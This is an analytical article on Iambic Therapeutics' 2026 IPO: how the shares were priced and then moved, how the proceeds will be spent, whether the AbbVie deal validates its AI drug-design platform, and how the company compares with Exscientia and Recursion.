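Iambic announced the AbbVie deal, launched Enchant v3 and filed its prospectus on the same day, 21 September 2026. It held its initial public offering (IPO) on the Nasdaq stock exchange just over three weeks later.

### From the filing to the first trades

The prospectus was the last of the three to appear. 24/7 Wall St. listed it at 4:26 p.m. New York time, shortly after the stock market closed. The prospectus did not yet include a price or the size of the sale.

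| Date in 2026 | Event | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | AbbVie deal, Enchant v3 and first public prospectus | Not set |
| 8 October | Amended prospectus offers 9.375 million shares | $15 to $17 |
| 14 October | Iambic sets the final price | $16 |
| 15 October | Trading begins under the symbol IAM | |
| 16 October | Second day of trading, around midday | About $24.50 |
| 9 November | Start of trading | $15.39 |

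Iambic priced its shares at $16, the midpoint of its range, and raised $150 million without changing the number of shares, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Iambic Therapeutics (IAM) prices IPO at $16, raising $150 million on Nasdaq* (2026). The range would have raised between $141 million and $159 million. The banks running the sale also had an option to buy another 1.4 million shares, which would add about $22 million at the same price.

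The shares rose about 53% in two days, but Iambic received none of that gain because it had already sold at $16. The buyers had a paper profit of about $80 million. At $24.50 a share, Iambic could have raised the same $150 million by selling 6.1 million shares.

The profit had disappeared by 9 November, when the shares opened at $15.39, 4% below the offer price, according to *Iambic Therapeutics (NASDAQ:IAM) Stock Rated Buy in New Coverage at Citigroup* (Johansen, 2026). Anyone who had bought at $24.50 had lost 37%. Johansen also gave a high of $25.00 and a low of $9.60 but did not explain either. If the low is accurate, the shares at one point traded 40% below the offer price.

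Large price swings are common when few shares are available to trade. The offering made up only about a fifth of Iambic's shares, and earlier investors usually agree not to sell for 180 days after an IPO, which would be until about mid-April 2027.

### Who bought the shares

Before the sale, two existing shareholders, ARK Investment Management and Duquesne Family Office, signalled that they might buy up to $60 million of shares, about 40% of the offering. ARK runs funds that invest in new technology, and Duquesne manages the fortune of the investor Stanley Druckenmiller. Such signals are not binding, so they could have bought less or nothing.

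Iambic director Evan Lockwood Rachlin bought 718,750 shares for $11.5 million on 16 October, Johansen reported. He paid $16 a share when the market price was about $24.50, so the shares almost certainly came from the offering. If ARK and Duquesne bought as much as they had signalled, they and Rachlin together bought nearly half of the offering.

The three investors' support shows that people who knew Iambic well wanted to own more of it. It is weaker evidence of the AbbVie deal's effect, because all three had already backed Iambic. Demand from new investors would be better evidence, but Iambic may have needed only about $80 million from investors other than these three.

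The first analysts' ratings are also weak evidence, because banks that sell a company's shares usually rate them favourably. J.P. Morgan, Jefferies, Bank of America and Citigroup led the sale. On 9 November, 25 days after trading began, Bank of America and Citigroup both advised clients to buy the shares and predicted prices of $30 and $22 respectively. Banks that sell a company's shares traditionally wait about that long before publishing research on it. By then, four analysts had given Iambic a "buy" rating, the same as the number of lead banks. Their average price target of $27.25 was 77% above the market price.

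### What the money is for

pharmaphorum reported how Iambic planned to spend $125 million of the proceeds. The last row of the table is the remainder.

| Planned use | Amount | Share of the $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| IAM1363, mid-stage trials | $75 million | 50% |
| IAM217, first trials in patients | $15 million | 10% |
| IAM-C1, first trials in patients | $15 million | 10% |
| AI platform | $20 million | 13% |
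| Banks' fees, other costs and general spending | About $25 million | 17% |

Iambic's own cancer drugs therefore account for $105 million, or 84% of the money with a stated purpose. AbbVie has no announced rights to any of them. IAM217, the least familiar of the three, blocks KIF18A, a protein that helps line up chromosomes when a cell divides. Some cancer cells with unstable chromosomes depend on KIF18A much more than healthy cells do. Iambic intends the drug for breast and ovarian cancers.

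Iambic set aside none of the money specifically for AbbVie's programmes. The $20 million for the platform could still help them, since AbbVie's scientists would benefit from a better version of Enchant if their contract covers it. AbbVie's upfront payment presumably pays for at least the early part of the joint work.

The $75 million for IAM1363 is unlikely to fund the drug through to approval. If the mid-stage trials go well, Iambic will probably have to raise more money for a larger trial. Investors who bought Iambic's shares mainly because of AbbVie were mostly funding cancer trials that don't involve AbbVie.

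### Whether the AbbVie deal raised the price

News coverage featured the deal most prominently at the time of the filing. pharmaphorum named AbbVie in the headline of its September article and covered the deal, the new model and the planned listing together. In October, it named AbbVie first among the partners Iambic's platform had attracted.

Later reports focused on the cancer drugs. *Iambic goes public with $150M IPO to accelerate clinical development* (Waldron, 2026) presented the sale as a way to pay for Iambic's cancer trials. 24/7 Wall St. did not mention AbbVie in its short reports on the price range and the final price. In November, Johansen described Iambic by its use of AI and by IAM1363, and did not mention AbbVie either.

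The valuation does not show an obvious benefit from the deal either. At $16 a share, the company was worth about $758 million, according to Nexithon Technologies. Subtracting the $150 million of new cash leaves about $608 million for the existing business. Forge's *Iambic Therapeutics IPO* gives a valuation of $671 million for a private share sale in April 2026, five months before the AbbVie announcement. On these figures, the business lost about 9% of its value between April and October, although it had gained a major partner and a new version of its main model.

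The comparison is rough because private valuations often include shares that employees may buy later, which the October figure may leave out. Companies also tend to price an IPO somewhat low so that all the shares sell. Without AbbVie, Iambic might have had to accept a lower price or postpone the sale. More than 20 biotech companies had listed in 2026 by early October, but the pace had slowed in the previous couple of months. Bell noted that Iambic raised much less than many other biotech companies had that year.

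Suppose AbbVie paid $40 million upfront and the collaboration had three programmes on the imaginary terms used earlier, each worth about $14.5 million today in milestones and royalties. The deal would then be worth about $84 million before subtracting the cost of the work. That is $1.80 for each of Iambic's 47 million shares, or 11% of the offer price. Between 16 October and 9 November the share price fell by more than $9, about five times the deal's hypothetical value per share, with no announced change to the AbbVie agreement.

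The deal could be worth more than this if investors took it as a sign that Iambic's technology works, because they would then also place a higher value on Iambic's own drugs and future partnerships.

### Whether the deal validates the technology

When Miller announced the deal, he said that it "reinforces Iambic's position as a leader" among companies with AI platforms for drug discovery. He added that early clinical data also supported that position.

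#### The case for

AbbVie's chemists have designed successful small molecules for decades, so they can judge whether a model's suggestions are better than their own. They could also have examined unpublished results under a confidentiality agreement, which outside investors could not do. AbbVie agreed to pay Iambic even though it could have used other AI suppliers or its own laboratories.

AbbVie was also the second large drugmaker in about seven months to sign a multi-year agreement with Iambic, after Takeda. Two companies are less likely to misjudge Iambic independently than one company is, since a single deal might come from one enthusiastic executive.

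#### The case against

The size of the upfront payment matters because it shows how much AbbVie was willing to risk. A payment of $100 million would suggest strong confidence, while $5 million might mean AbbVie was doing little more than trying out the collaboration. Investors could not tell from the announcement which figure was closer. AbbVie does sometimes disclose financial terms, and it published a headline value for its Neomorph deal, though not the upfront payment.

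AbbVie also did not announce a purchase of Iambic's shares, although it bought shares in EvolveImmune as part of their 2024 agreement. Buying shares would have been a stronger endorsement, because AbbVie would have lost money if Iambic as a whole did badly.

EvolveImmune's chief executive, Stephen Bloch, said the agreement offered "tremendous validation" of his company's platform, according to Onco This Week's *AbbVie and EvolveImmune Therapeutics Announce Collaboration and Option-to-License Agreement*. Small companies often describe deals with large drugmakers this way. AbbVie can absorb some failures, so it could sensibly sign an agreement with a supplier even if it thought the supplier had only a one-in-three chance of improving on AbbVie's methods.

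How strongly a deal suggests that a company's methods are good depends on how selective drugmakers are. As an invented example, suppose half of all AI drug design companies have methods clearly better than a drugmaker's own. If large drugmakers sign deals with 60% of the better companies and 30% of the others, a deal raises the chance that a company is one of the better ones from 50% to 67%. If they sign with 50% of the others, the chance rises only to 55%. In the first case, a second, independent deal would raise the chance to 80%, but AbbVie knew about Takeda's agreement when it signed, so the two decisions were not fully independent. Nobody outside AbbVie knows how many AI suppliers it turned down.

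#### The timing

Iambic announced the deal on the day it most needed good news, which is a reason for caution. But disclosure rules can also explain the timing. A prospectus has to include the facts that matter to investors, so Iambic could hardly leave out a major new agreement. Once the prospectus was public, Iambic had no reason to delay the announcement.

US rules let a company submit a draft prospectus to regulators privately, but it must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the sale to investors. Iambic published its price range, which usually marks the start of those presentations, 17 days after its public filing. It had therefore probably planned the listing for months, and may have been negotiating with AbbVie at the same time. A planned listing date can push a small company to accept worse terms, but it would not improve AbbVie's scientists' opinion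 of the technology.

#### The missing drug

The collaboration has not produced a drug, which is unsurprising after less than three months. Miller's reference to clinical data can only mean IAM1363, which predates the first finished version of Enchant. The clinical data and the AbbVie deal therefore support each other less than he suggests.

Nexithon Technologies argues that nothing in Iambic's filings shows that AI gets drugs from the laboratory to the clinic faster. That claim is too strong, given how quickly IAM1363 reached its first trial, though one fast programme is limited evidence.

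The deal is moderate evidence that AbbVie's scientists found Iambic's technology useful enough to try on real programmes. It is much weaker evidence that the technology will produce better drugs, which the investors who bought shares in October also needed to believe.

### What happened to Exscientia and Recursion

Two earlier AI drug companies also had large partners when they went public or soon afterwards. Exscientia, based in Oxford, England, used AI to design small molecules, much as Iambic does. Recursion, based in Salt Lake City, photographs cells under many conditions and uses AI to find patterns that might lead to a drug. The table compares both companies with Iambic.

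| Company | Listing price | Upfront payments from large partners | Shares afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exscientia | $22 in October 2021 | Bristol Myers Squibb, $50 million (2021); Sanofi, $100 million (2022) | Down about 80% by the time it agreed to a sale in 2024 |
| Recursion | $18 in April 2021 | Roche and Genentech, $150 million (2021) | Just under $4 in October 2026, down 78% |
| Iambic | $16 in October 2026 | Takeda and AbbVie, amounts undisclosed | $15.39 on 9 November 2026, down 4% |

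Exscientia's agreement with Sanofi, a French drugmaker, resembled AbbVie's with Iambic. It covered up to 15 small-molecule drugs in oncology and immunology, with up to $5.2 billion in milestone payments on top of the $100 million. Two and a half years later, Recursion agreed to buy Exscientia for about $688 million. Investors therefore valued all of Exscientia's drugs, technology, cash and partnerships at about 13% of the headline milestones from Sanofi alone.

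Exscientia's shareholders continued to lose money after the sale, in which they received 0.7729 of a Recursion share for each of their own. Someone who paid $22 a share in Exscientia's IPO and never sold would have had about $3 per original share in October 2026, a loss of 86%.

The partnerships did not protect shareholders from these losses, mainly because they could not make up for failures among the companies' own drugs. Exscientia stopped developing its leading cancer drug, EXS-21546, in 2023. Recursion dropped its most advanced drug, REC-994, in 2025 after longer-term results in patients with a brain blood vessel disease did not confirm early signs of benefit. The money from partners was also small compared with the companies' spending. Recursion's $150 million from Roche and Genentech would have covered only about four months of its 2024 losses.

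The money helped both companies. Without it, they would have had to sell more shares or cut more research, and shareholders might have lost even more. Partners can keep a company in business longer, but its share price still depends on whether investors expect its drugs to succeed.

Both companies listed in 2021, when investors were paying high prices for biotech shares. The whole sector fell sharply over the following year, so part of their fall had little to do with AI or partnerships. Each was worth more than $2 billion at its listing price, roughly three or more times Iambic's valuation. Iambic's shares therefore have less far to fall if the company disappoints investors.

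Bell, who interviewed Miller after the IPO, wrote that Iambic expects to follow a different course from these companies. A drug Iambic designed itself had already shrunk tumours in patients, which gave it one advantage the others lacked when they listed. Exscientia's drugs were still in phase 1 and had no comparable results, and Recursion's most advanced drugs were existing compounds that it hoped to put to new uses.

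Iambic has a similar weakness, because half of the money from its IPO is going to a single drug, IAM1363. If IAM1363 failed, Iambic's shares would probably fall heavily, even though the AbbVie collaboration could continue unchanged. IAM1363 is years ahead of any drug that AbbVie's programmes could produce.
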